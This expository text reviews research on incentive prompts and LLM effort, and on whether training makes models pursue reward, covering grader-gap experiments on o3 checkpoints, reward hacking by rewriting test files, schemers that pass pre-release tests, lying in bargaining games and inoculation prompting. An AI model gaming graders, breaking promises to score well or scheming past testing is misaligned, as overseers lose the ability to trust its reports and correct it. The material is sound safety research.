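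Changing the wording while keeping the payoffs can test for recognition. Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the story in their bluffing game with a formal description, and then with a bare list of payoffs. GPT-4o mini's rate of bluffing on low numbers rose from 8% to between 65% and 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at about 59%. The story may have led GPT-4o mini to treat bluffing as dishonest, or the new wording may have made the option easier to notice. The new versions dropped the word "bluff" and added a display of the range of claims open to the agent in each round. Changing the story and the display separately could show which of them mattered.

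## Prompt experiments on offers, threats and effort

A promised reward or a threatened penalty may change how well an agent works, as well as which option it picks. A courier who earns a bonus for punctuality can drive the same round faster. If a language model's only task is to write an essay for a competition, a prize can affect only the quality of the writing.

As with pay for success in a contract, a best responder works harder only if the prize's value to it, multiplied by the extra chance of winning, exceeds the disutility of the extra effort. A larger prize makes no difference to an agent that doesn't believe the offer, gains nothing from the prize, or already works as hard as it can. Nor does it matter to an agent for which effort has no disutility, since any prize of positive value is then enough.

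Users began promising tips to chatbots after a social media post claimed this improved the answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes a test of this on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. One version of the prompt ended "I won't tip by the way", and four others offered $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 "for a perfect response". Only the offers ask for a perfect response, so that request alone might explain any improvement over the no-tip version. Comparing $1 with $1,000 avoids this problem because only the amount changes.

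### Prizes that a model prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first estimated how much models valued different outcomes, then offered those outcomes as prizes. They gave seven models thousands of forced choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giraffes or saving one jellyfish. Some outcomes were political policies, and others were saving the lives of people of a particular religion or country, or animals of a particular species. They used each model's choices to fit its utility for each outcome. As in logit response, the larger the difference in utility, the more often the model chooses the higher-utility outcome.

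The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve because three of the four types involved numbers of lives, and the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group.

The models then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and named a prize, which was something a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in whether the prize came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the prizes, and the majority decided which text was better.

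Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges. In the first, both versions offered healthcare at a children's hospital as the prize, but in one they also told the model that the competition was important and that it needed to do well. In the second, they told the model that it was either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. In the third, winning in one version would fund a harmful cause, of the kind that safety training had probably taught models to reject, and the other version offered no prize. The table leaves out ties.

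| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liked prize against disliked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The exhortation clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the "world-class" label in 10, and the liked prize in none.

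A larger difference in utility between the prizes didn't reliably help either. The differences ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 units, and each extra unit multiplied the odds that the entry with the liked prize would win by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. At the top of that interval, a difference of four units would raise the win rate from 50% to about 63%, so a moderate effect of very unequal prizes remains possible. Grant abstracts came closest to showing an effect. Those with a liked prize won 53.8% of the time and were about five words longer, but neither difference is reliable after accounting for the number of comparisons.

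### What the judges can detect

The judges declared a tie in 54% of the comparisons between liked and disliked prizes, so they could have missed small improvements due to a prize, though they easily detected the effect of an exhortation.

Length may account for part of that effect, because the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Exhorted essays were 17 words longer on average, and exhorted incident reports were 66 words longer. After adjusting for length, Zhou and Ackerman still found deeper arguments in the exhorted essays and more concrete plans in the incident reports. But those ratings came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If language models share preferences in prose that people don't have, the 76.8% figure may overstate how much the exhortation improved the texts.

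Programming problems avoid this difficulty because a program either passes its tests or fails. On LiveCodeBench, a set of such problems, the models solved 57.7% when offered a prize they liked, 59.5% when offered one they disliked and 57.3% when offered none. This supports the finding that prizes do little, but it doesn't show whether an exhortation improves the work by any standard other than the judges'. Running the exhortation on the same problems would test that.

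The result for harmful causes is ambiguous for another reason. The affected essays, abstracts and reports were 15 to 25 words shorter. A model might write worse because a winning entry would fund the cause, which would be a response to an incentive. But it might also write less whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, whatever the consequences. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the sponsor fund the harmful cause only if the entry *loses*. The model would then write better than usual if it was responding to the incentive, but still worse if it was reacting only to the mention of harm.

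### Pay for correct answers

Economists measure human effort with dull tasks such as counting the zeros in a table or decoding letters, because people do more of this work when they earn more for it. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using five prompts. Two prompts offered $0.50 for each correct answer, and two stated that there was no pay. One prompt in each pair also told the model that it was a human participant in a research experiment. The fifth prompt mentioned neither pay nor humans.

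| Prompt | No pay | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.1% correct | 68.6% correct |
| "You are a human participant" | 68.6% correct | 68.6% correct |

With the fifth prompt, accuracy was 68.5%. Each figure covers 3,680 answers. In the standard version, their estimates imply that pay raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%, with a 95% interval from a 9% fall to a 20% rise. (Some of their published p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but this interval uses only their coefficients and standard errors.)

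Asking the models to act as human participants tested whether they imitate how people respond to pay. If they did, pay should have mattered more under that request, but it made no difference. However, the models had little chance to show extra effort. Without pay, they answered every addition problem correctly and were right at least 90% of the time on three other tasks. On harder tasks, such as sudoku, a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer left little room for longer reasoning. Every prompt, including the one that mentioned neither pay nor humans, also told the model to be as accurate as possible.

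A prompt can change how many tokens a language model writes, and so how much computation it uses, even if the computation for each token is fixed. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a model has no effort to adjust, on the grounds that each query triggers a fixed process that depends on the model's architecture. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models wrote longer reports when exhorted, and the models trained with L1 adjusted the length of their reasoning to a target in the prompt.

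### Verbal and structural incentives

Developers often write sentences such as "you are graded on accuracy" into a model's instructions. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, argue that such sentences have no effect unless the structure of the task also changes. They tested six models in six settings where misleading others could help a model succeed, and varied the incentive from none to strong. They measured manipulation instead of the quality of the work, so their results are only indirect evidence about effort.

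Zaman and colleagues' clearest result comes from a bargaining game in which two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. Each copy knows its true value and can gain by overstating it. The penalty for a false statement was 0, 80 or 250 points. At 250, the penalty exceeds any possible gain from lying, and the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, as best response predicts. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without extended reasoning, hardly changed its behaviour. Zaman and colleagues suspect that it did not weigh the penalty against the gain, but one model is not enough evidence that reasoning made the difference.

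The table gives the average size of the change in manipulation as the incentive grew.

| Setting | Strongest incentive | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Penalty of 250 for a false statement | 0.250 |
| Committee | Success depends mainly on a favoured candidate winning | 0.181 |
| Sorting email | Messages on one topic count against the model's score | 0.079 |
| Shared fund | Final token balance is the only measure of success | 0.054 |
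| Debate | Change in jurors' beliefs is the only measure of success | 0.014 |
| Sales | 100 points for each sale | 0.010 |

Zaman and colleagues count the first two incentives as structural and the other four as verbal, but their appendix lists the committee incentive as verbal. If the appendix is right, the bargaining penalty is the only structural incentive, and the average slopes for verbal incentives range from 0.010 to 0.181. Zaman and colleagues also warn that slope sizes are not directly comparable across tasks, which weakens any division based on size.

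The six models differed widely when sorting email. The slope was 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4, but no higher than 0.042 for any of the other four. Zaman and colleagues had decided in advance to call the incentive inert if the slope was below 0.10. The average was below that limit, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 clearly responded to a sentence about their score.

Both kinds are stated incentives, because even the bargaining penalty reached the model only as text. Each copy committed to a value once, so it could not have learned from an earlier penalty. A more likely difference is that the bargaining prompt attached a penalty to a particular act, which the model could compare with the gain from lying. A seller that earns 100 points per sale learns only that it should sell, which it was already trying to do. The strongest email incentive falls between the two, because it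 specifies which messages lower the model's score. This difference would also explain why some models responded so precisely to query costs in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, where the prompt gave the payoff of each action.

An experimenter could test this explanation by keeping the sales task and adding a sentence to the prompt that says each false answer to a buyer loses points. If the sentence reduced lying as much as the bargaining penalty did, its content would matter more than whether it is called structural.

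### A career hint to an auditor

The prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment went to other people or animals. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) studied benefits that the model itself would receive in the role it played. The model acted as a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated the reserve a client should record, for example to cover unpaid debts. Someone then told it that its estimate was too high or too low and asked it to reconsider, without giving new evidence.

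In some versions the challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, who added that promotions were coming up and the model was the front runner. In others it was the client's finance chief, who added that the company would soon be hiring and was impressed with the model's work. Any extra sentence might change the response, so other versions replaced the hint with a harmless remark, such as news that a team meeting had moved to Thursday.

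Wang tested twelve model versions, counting different reasoning settings separately, and the table shows five of them. The first three columns give the average movement towards the partner's view, as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's expectation. The last two columns show how often the model's explanation called the hint a threat to its independence or used similar words.

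| Model | No remark | Harmless remark | Promotion hint | Threat named: promotion | Threat named: client job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 1 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25 | 10 | 2 | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31 | 9 | 0 | 42% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 68 | 51 | 15 | 22% | 99% |

Across all twelve versions and both challengers, the hints reduced movement by 11.8 points compared with no remark, but only 5.8 points compared with a harmless one, so about half of the apparent effect came from adding any sentence at all. The hints also raised the share of cases that the model referred to a manager or partner by 41 percentage points compared with the harmless remark.

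Praise may explain some of the remaining reduction. Both hints compliment the model, and a model told its work is good has less reason to revise it. An earlier wording of the partner's harmless remark mentioned that the working papers were in good order, and that alone made models yield less. When Wang compared the hints with this wording, the hints significantly reduced movement in only four of the twelve versions. Praise does not obviously explain why models reported the hints or called them threats.

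A payoff model that counts a promotion as a gain from yielding predicts the opposite result. But neither challenger promised anything in return for a new estimate, and the front runner for promotion might expect to be promoted either way. Wang suggests testing an explicit exchange, such as a promotion that depends on revising the estimate.

The models seem to have treated the hints as information about the challenger's motives. Opus called the client's hint of a job a threat every time, but never said this of the partner's hint of a promotion. Wang points out that the audit profession's code makes the same distinction: it lists employment with a client as a threat to independence, but not promotion within the firm. The offer may have worked mainly as a cue to behave like a careful auditor. Giving similar hints to a model playing a salesperson could show how much the response depends on the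 role.

### Why a better prize may not improve the work

The easiest explanation to reject is that Zhou and Ackerman's models were already writing as well as they could, because the exhortation improved their writing. The liked prizes did no better than the prompt that the exhortation had improved on, winning 48.6% of comparisons (interval 45.7% to 51.4%). These controls apply only to the writing tasks, so Belotti and colleagues' models might still have been at their limit on many tasks.

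Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay test with reasoning turned on, and offering prizes the models liked still made no reliable difference, so lack of time to think is not a good explanation either.

The models might have disregarded the prize because the prompt told them not to mention the sponsor or the competition, and the essay version added that they should focus only on the topic. The prize's position may also have mattered, since it came before the task while the exhortation came at the end. However, the harmful causes appeared in the same place as the prizes and did affect the writing, so the models had not simply overlooked that part of the prompt. An attractive prize may still be easier to disregard than an alarming one. Moving the prize to the end of the prompt would make the comparison with the exhortation fairer.

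None of these controls shows whether the models *believed* the offer. A model can choose between two outcomes without believing that either will happen, because it only has to say which would be better. But a prize can motivate extra work only if the model expects the sponsor to pay and expects better writing to improve its chances. The effect of harmful causes doesn't settle this, since a model may avoid helping a cause it thinks is fictional. Experimenters could ask each model how likely it thinks the funding is, and check whether prizes work better when the answer is high. They could also show it earlier rounds in which the sponsor paid some winners but not others.

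Another possible explanation is that effort has no downside for the model. A model that maximizes its utility would then work equally hard to save one life or a thousand, because both are better than saving nobody. Many of the disliked prizes were also better than nothing. Their low utilities do not show that the model would rather have no prize, because Zhou and Ackerman set the average utility to zero, not the utility of doing nothing. But such a model would also have done its best for the children's hospital, so the exhortation could not have made it try harder. The explanation works only if the model learned something new from the exhortation about what the judges wanted, such as a longer text.

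The policies offered as prizes provide a further test, because most of the models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion lowest among them. If a model preferred to prevent the ban, it should have written worse to avoid winning, even if it had no reason to save effort. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect of utility for any of the four types of prize.

Prompts with the word "world-class" produced better texts than prompts with the word "skilled", although neither offered a greater reward. This supports the view that prompts improve work by describing the kind of work to produce. The exhortation may have worked in the same way, but it was not purely an instruction because it also stressed the importance of winning. An experimenter could combine a plain request for the best possible essay with a large prize, a small prize or no prize. If only the request mattered, all three versions should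 improve the essays equally.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude more broadly that the preferences a model reports in forced choices are not motives, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their results support the first claim for writing quality in the seven models they tested, which did not include the latest frontier models. The second claim needs more care, because a preference can affect which option a model chooses without affecting how hard it works. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. A model that ranks one nationality above another may write equally good essays for both and still favour the first when asked to divide an aid budget.

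## Experiments on whether training makes a model pursue reward itself

A coding agent trained on thousands of graded tasks will usually pass its tests. Training may have made it good at writing working programs, or good at predicting what the grader will accept. As long as the grader accepts only working programs, both kinds of agent produce them, but they behave differently once the grader makes mistakes, changes or disappears.

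The prize experiments say little about this, because the prizes had no connection with the scores that had shaped the models in training.

### The argument that reward need not become the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward will usually not be a trained agent's main goal. He uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward to a completed task when it can have only one.

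In his main example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. The policy-gradient update makes the successful actions more likely, along with the processing that led to them, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI never considered the button while tidying, the update doesn't strengthen any thoughts about the button. The AI may later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and it would then tidy less.

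This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy, because the guarantee requires the agent to keep trying everything. Turner argues that no agent in the real world explores like that. For example, people who have never tried a drug won't necessarily seek it out, even if it would be extremely rewarding.

He also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in the room. Training then selects just as strongly for agents that pursue red objects as for agents that pursue reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

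Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, and wrote that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. That gap matters because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders. Turner accepts that if someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, that thought is strengthened too. Likewise, if a language model sometimes reasons about its grader before it answers, a high score can strengthen that reasoning along with the answer.

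### Selection and learned procedures

In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that training should favour a policy of choosing whatever will lead to reward, at least in a system that understands the world well. When getting reward and completing the task require different actions, such a policy earns more reward than one that tries to complete the task. He added that imperfect exploration would not plausibly prevent this unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

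This selection is faster when the agent already tries to satisfy the grader more often. Suppose a coding agent starts each run by trying either to solve the task or to satisfy the grader, and the tests are faulty in 2% of tasks. Trying to satisfy the grader then earns 0.02 more reward on average. We can treat this as a choice between two actions, like the household robot's choice of route, with the same learning rate of 0.1. If the agent initially tries to satisfy the grader in 1% of runs, it takes about 27,000 average updates to reach 50%. If it initially does so in 1 run in 10,000, it takes about 2.5 million, and if it never does so, it can't learn to. With faulty tests in 20% of tasks, both update counts are ten times smaller.

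Both arguments can therefore hold, for different agents. Training cannot reinforce reasoning about a grader in an agent that has no concept of one. If a language model often reasons about graders, training has many chances to reinforce that reasoning, and each faulty test makes the reasoning more advantageous.

Another reply to Turner is that a learning rule that doesn't pursue reward can still produce a policy that does. For example, a network might repeatedly choose left or right, where one side gives 1 point, the other gives nothing, and the rewarded side switches from time to time. If the network's input includes its recent choices and their rewards, policy-gradient training can teach it to try the other side after a few failures. After training stops and the weights are fixed, the network still switches sides when the reward does. A network without this history in its input would keep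 choosing the side it had learned.

This shows that reward can guide a policy's choices after training, but it doesn't refute Turner's prediction about goals. In this game, getting the reward is the task, so the network never has to choose between them.

### The behavioural selection model

The behavioural selection model gives both sides a common way to state their claims. It treats a trained model's behaviour as the work of many internal patterns, such as habits, rules and aims, and asks which of them would gain influence through the behaviour they cause. For a coding agent whose reward combines test results with a score from an automated reviewer, a simple causal graph looks like this:

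$$\text{actions} \to \begin{matrix}\text{tests passed}\\ \text{reviewer's score}\end{matrix} \to \text{reward} \to \begin{matrix}\text{influence in}\\ \text{deployment}\end{matrix} \to \begin{matrix}\text{long-run}\\ \text{results}\end{matrix}$$

An arrow means that one thing helps to cause the next. Reward leads to influence in deployment because the updates strengthen whatever produced the rewarded actions, and the strengthened pattern then shapes what the AI does after training. In this causal model, a pattern is fit if the actions it favours help to cause its own influence through the links the arrows show.

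Training can favor an aim anywhere in the graph. A model that wants reward will act to get it. A model with an aim to the right of influence, such as gaining resources years later, will also act to get reward if it understands that it must score well to have any effect in deployment. Researchers call this scheming. A set of aims and habits to the left of reward, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering the reviewer in other tasks, can also earn the highest score if it covers every kind of task in training.

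Training usually favors the aim the developer intended slightly less than the aim of getting reward. An agent that aims only to write working programs loses reward whenever a faulty test rejects a correct program. But training rarely runs long enough to leave only the most strongly favored patterns, so the outcome also depends on where the model starts. Aims have an advantage if they are simple, already familiar from pretraining, or produce good actions early in training.

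The graph leaves out much of what developers do. They test a model before release and may retrain it if they dislike the results, which adds a second path to influence. Suppose a developer credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward on the current task accepts, which gives the developer a reason not to release it. A schemer may refuse the offer to improve its chances of release. Testing can therefore remove simple reward-seekers but leave schemers.

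### Predictions for a changed reward

Telling these motives apart requires changing the reward after training. Suppose a developer freezes the coding agent's weights and then convinces the agent that the grader now rewards short programs, whether or not they work.

| What training produced | Belief that the grader pays for short programs | Belief that nobody grades the work |
|---|---|---|
| A habit or aim of writing working programs | Working programs | Working programs |
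| An aim of pleasing the grader | Short programs, even if they fail | No clear prediction |
| A long-term aim that a good score serves | Short programs, if the score still affects that aim | Whatever serves that aim |

The weights must not be updated on the new reward. If training resumed with a reward for short programs, an agent acting out of habit would eventually change too, as long as it sometimes wrote a short program. The agent that wants to please the grader differs in that it changes as soon as its beliefs change, before it has received any reward under the new rule.

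### A measure of reward-seeking

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI built an experiment around this idea. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has a notion of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring program in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor in deployment. The definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose.

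Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest way to change a model's belief, but capable models often suspect a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the contrast between grader and user as a trap and wrote the code that the user preferred. The experiments also required the models to accept some unlikely claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of quotation mark.

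They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and manuals that treat a false claim as fact. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on that information, because a model might have copied such an example.

Most of the beliefs concerned harmless choices of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, and put text in single or double quotation marks. A program can also handle errors quietly or stop when one occurs. None of these options is correct in general, so a model has little reason to choose one apart from habit and what it thinks others want.

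### The grader gap and the need for two copies

If a model uses comprehensions more often after reading that the grader rewards them, it may want to please the grader. It may instead have inferred that users like them too, or it may use them more because it has just read thousands of documents about them. Højmark and colleagues call the inference about other people's wishes "belief transfer". In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and started using them. The shift was about the same size whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from it whom a model was trying to please.

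In the final design, the documents also describe an opposing authority with the reverse preference, which can be users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. One copy of the model learns that the grader, *G*, prefers feature *f* and the other authority, *D*, prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. In Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' summary for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the measure is

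$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f) ,$$

where each rate is the share of a copy's programs that show feature *f*.

Logit response shows what the second copy adds. Let *h* be the log-odds of using comprehensions from habit and from reading about them, *g* the shift when the grader prefers them, and *d* the shift when the other authority does. The log-odds are then *h* + *g* − *d* in the first copy and *h* − *g* + *d* in the second. Subtracting gives

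$$(h+g-d)-(h-g+d) = 2(g-d) ,$$

so the habit cancels out. With only one copy, *h* would remain, and a model that had always liked comprehensions would look eager to please. Højmark and colleagues also use the log-odds version of the gap for many of their results, because a percentage cannot rise much when it is already near 100.

The gap measures how much more weight a model gives the grader than the other authority, so a model that cares strongly and equally about both has a gap of zero, as does a model that ignores both. Like the sensitivities fitted to prompt experiments, *g* combines how much a model cares about the grader with how firmly it holds the new belief, so a larger gap could just mean that the documents convinced the model more.

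### Checks on models with known aims

The researchers built three models with known aims before measuring models whose aims were unknown. They started from gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, and trained one copy to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they collected runs in which the model had followed instructions to serve one authority, rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of those instructions, and trained the copy on the edited runs.

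On short Python problems, each of the three models favoured the authority it was trained to please. When the documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences, the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader preferred them than if users did. Results on three other sets of coding tasks also mostly matched the training, except that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users.

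Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and that the user-pleasing model had learned its aim least well. The user-pleasing model's gap still moved towards users compared with the original's. Changes in the gap between versions of one model are more trustworthy than the gap's sign in a single version, because any bias that makes the documents about graders more persuasive affects the sign but mostly cancels out when versions are compared.

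A better check came from two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained separately. The training rewarded the models when their programs passed tests, and both learned to rewrite the test files. The table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions on the short Python problems, before and after this training.

| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
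|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The rise in gpt-oss-120b suggests that training on a few tricks also taught it to pay attention to what graders reward, because a narrow habit of editing test files would not make a model change its programming style when it reads about a grader's preferences. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matches Redwood's impression that it had learned less from the training. Another possible reason is that the documents described OpenAI's grader, which a model from another company may not treat as its own.

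### Results during the training of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run trained only capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

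Averaged over all tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps between pairs without the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps might have been expected to grow too, although a model that cared equally about both authorities would have shown no gap however well it absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. They concluded that neither better absorption nor longer reasoning explained the growth in the grader's advantage.

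The increase varied by task. It was large and nearly steady on the short Python problems and on a task about broken promises. It was smaller, and sometimes absent, on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers do not know why, but the models may care less about graders in those settings or recall the documents less often.

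### Promises and the grader

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because the use of quotation marks is not a moral matter. In the broken-promises task, a model has to finish a program but needs a supervisor's permission to use the editing tool. To get permission, the model must promise never to use that tool. It can then finish the program only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy read that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

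| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint also reacted much more strongly than the early one in another task, where success required falsifying a regulatory report.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed almost nothing, while learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The simplest explanation is that the model already assumed that finishing the task would score well, which had usually been true in its training. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect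 that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. If so, comparing a single copy with its starting point would have mixed that effect with the effect of learning what the grader rewards.

Each rate also comes from only one fine-tuned copy of the model. In a separate check on a smaller model, five repeats of one setting gave rates within 6 points of each other, but the repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more. Such variation is far too small to explain the late checkpoint's 78-point difference, but the early checkpoint's 16-point difference is less certain.

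### What the results mean for the dispute

These results count against the view that training instills only task-specific habits. The model's behavior depended on what the grader supposedly rewards, which would not happen if the model had only a fixed habit of finishing programs. This dependence grew during training, as expected from Christiano's argument.

These results are still compatible with Turner's account of how training works. If a model sometimes considers the grader and scores well as a result, updates will strengthen that tendency like any other. Turner's definition involves a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, and most of these tasks do not offer that choice. In the broken-promises task, for example, the action that satisfies the grader also completes the program.

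An example in the summary for OpenAI comes closer. A user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model decides to satisfy the grader and answers 4. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it shows that such choices occur but not how often.

In a wider set of prompt tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned in writing about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would therefore miss some of these actions. Penalising a model for its written reasoning can also change that reasoning more than it changes the model's behaviour.

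The study doesn't show why the late checkpoint follows the grader. A model that values approval and a schemer that wants to avoid retraining would both have broken the promise. To tell them apart, an experimenter could keep the grader's preferences fixed and change what the model believes will happen after a bad score. If the model stopped pleasing the grader once it believed that scores could no longer affect its weights or release, it was probably seeking approval as a means to something else.

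### Limits for released models

None of the o3 checkpoints is the model that OpenAI released. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, or it might only teach a model that graders reward honesty, without making it seek reward any less. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so a model could pass an ordinary honesty test in either case. Measuring the gap before and after safety training would help distinguish these outcomes.

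All the evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming problems. Højmark and colleagues say their results apply to the kinds of task they tested. A model may think about graders when it codes but not when it chats, because most of its graded practice was in coding. The study also leaves out authorities that might influence a released model more, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior.

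A small gap in a new model would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable effects, and models sometimes failed to recall a belief during a complex task even though they could state it when asked. The method may also stop working if future models learn to recognise implanted beliefs. Fine-tuning changes the model, so side effects of the documents could be mistaken for properties of the original.

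### How framing changes what a model learns

If training can strengthen a general tendency to please graders, how a model interprets the rewarded act matters. Inoculation prompting is meant to change that interpretation. The trainer keeps the flawed reward or examples but adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model on answers that are always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts include the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed.

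Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small language model, to imitate programs, all of which passed the visible test by returning a fixed value and failed on other inputs. Without an added instruction, the model learned to cheat in the same way. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions tried, it did better than before training.

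One explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. When a model learns to imitate an answer, the push towards that answer is proportional to 1 minus its current probability (the same derivative appears in the policy gradient). If the model would cheat 5% of the time, the push is 0.95. If the instruction has raised this to 90%, the push is only 0.10. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But in the fifth case, the Qwen model just described, several instructions worked even though none made the model cheat before training.

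The model may instead learn the bad behaviour but link it to the instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking in reinforcement learning, gives evidence for this. Two models were trained with an added sentence about how to pass the test. They exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time when the sentence was present and almost never when it was absent.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* suggests that part of the benefit may come from *any* difference between training and test prompts. A model might link its bad behaviour to an irrelevant sentence just as well. Wichers and colleagues tested irrelevant instructions, such as a request not to write C#, and found that they worked much worse than requests to cheat. In another experiment, their training data always gave high ratings to restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience. Naming ambience in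 the instruction prevented most of the damage, while naming a different feature helped much less. The content of an instruction therefore matters, even if changing the prompt accounts for some of the effect.

It is also hard to predict which wording will work. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues got good results from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" and much worse ones after changing "Behave" to "Respond". According to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

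### Behaviour that returns with the right cue

A behaviour that depends on a cue may come back when a similar cue appears. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can then misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), inoculation prompting removed this wider misbehaviour on standard test questions, but it returned when the prompt contained the training instruction or harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

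Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed good examples in with the bad ones. A version of GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave bad answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate was 25%. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would conclude that the good examples had solved the problem.

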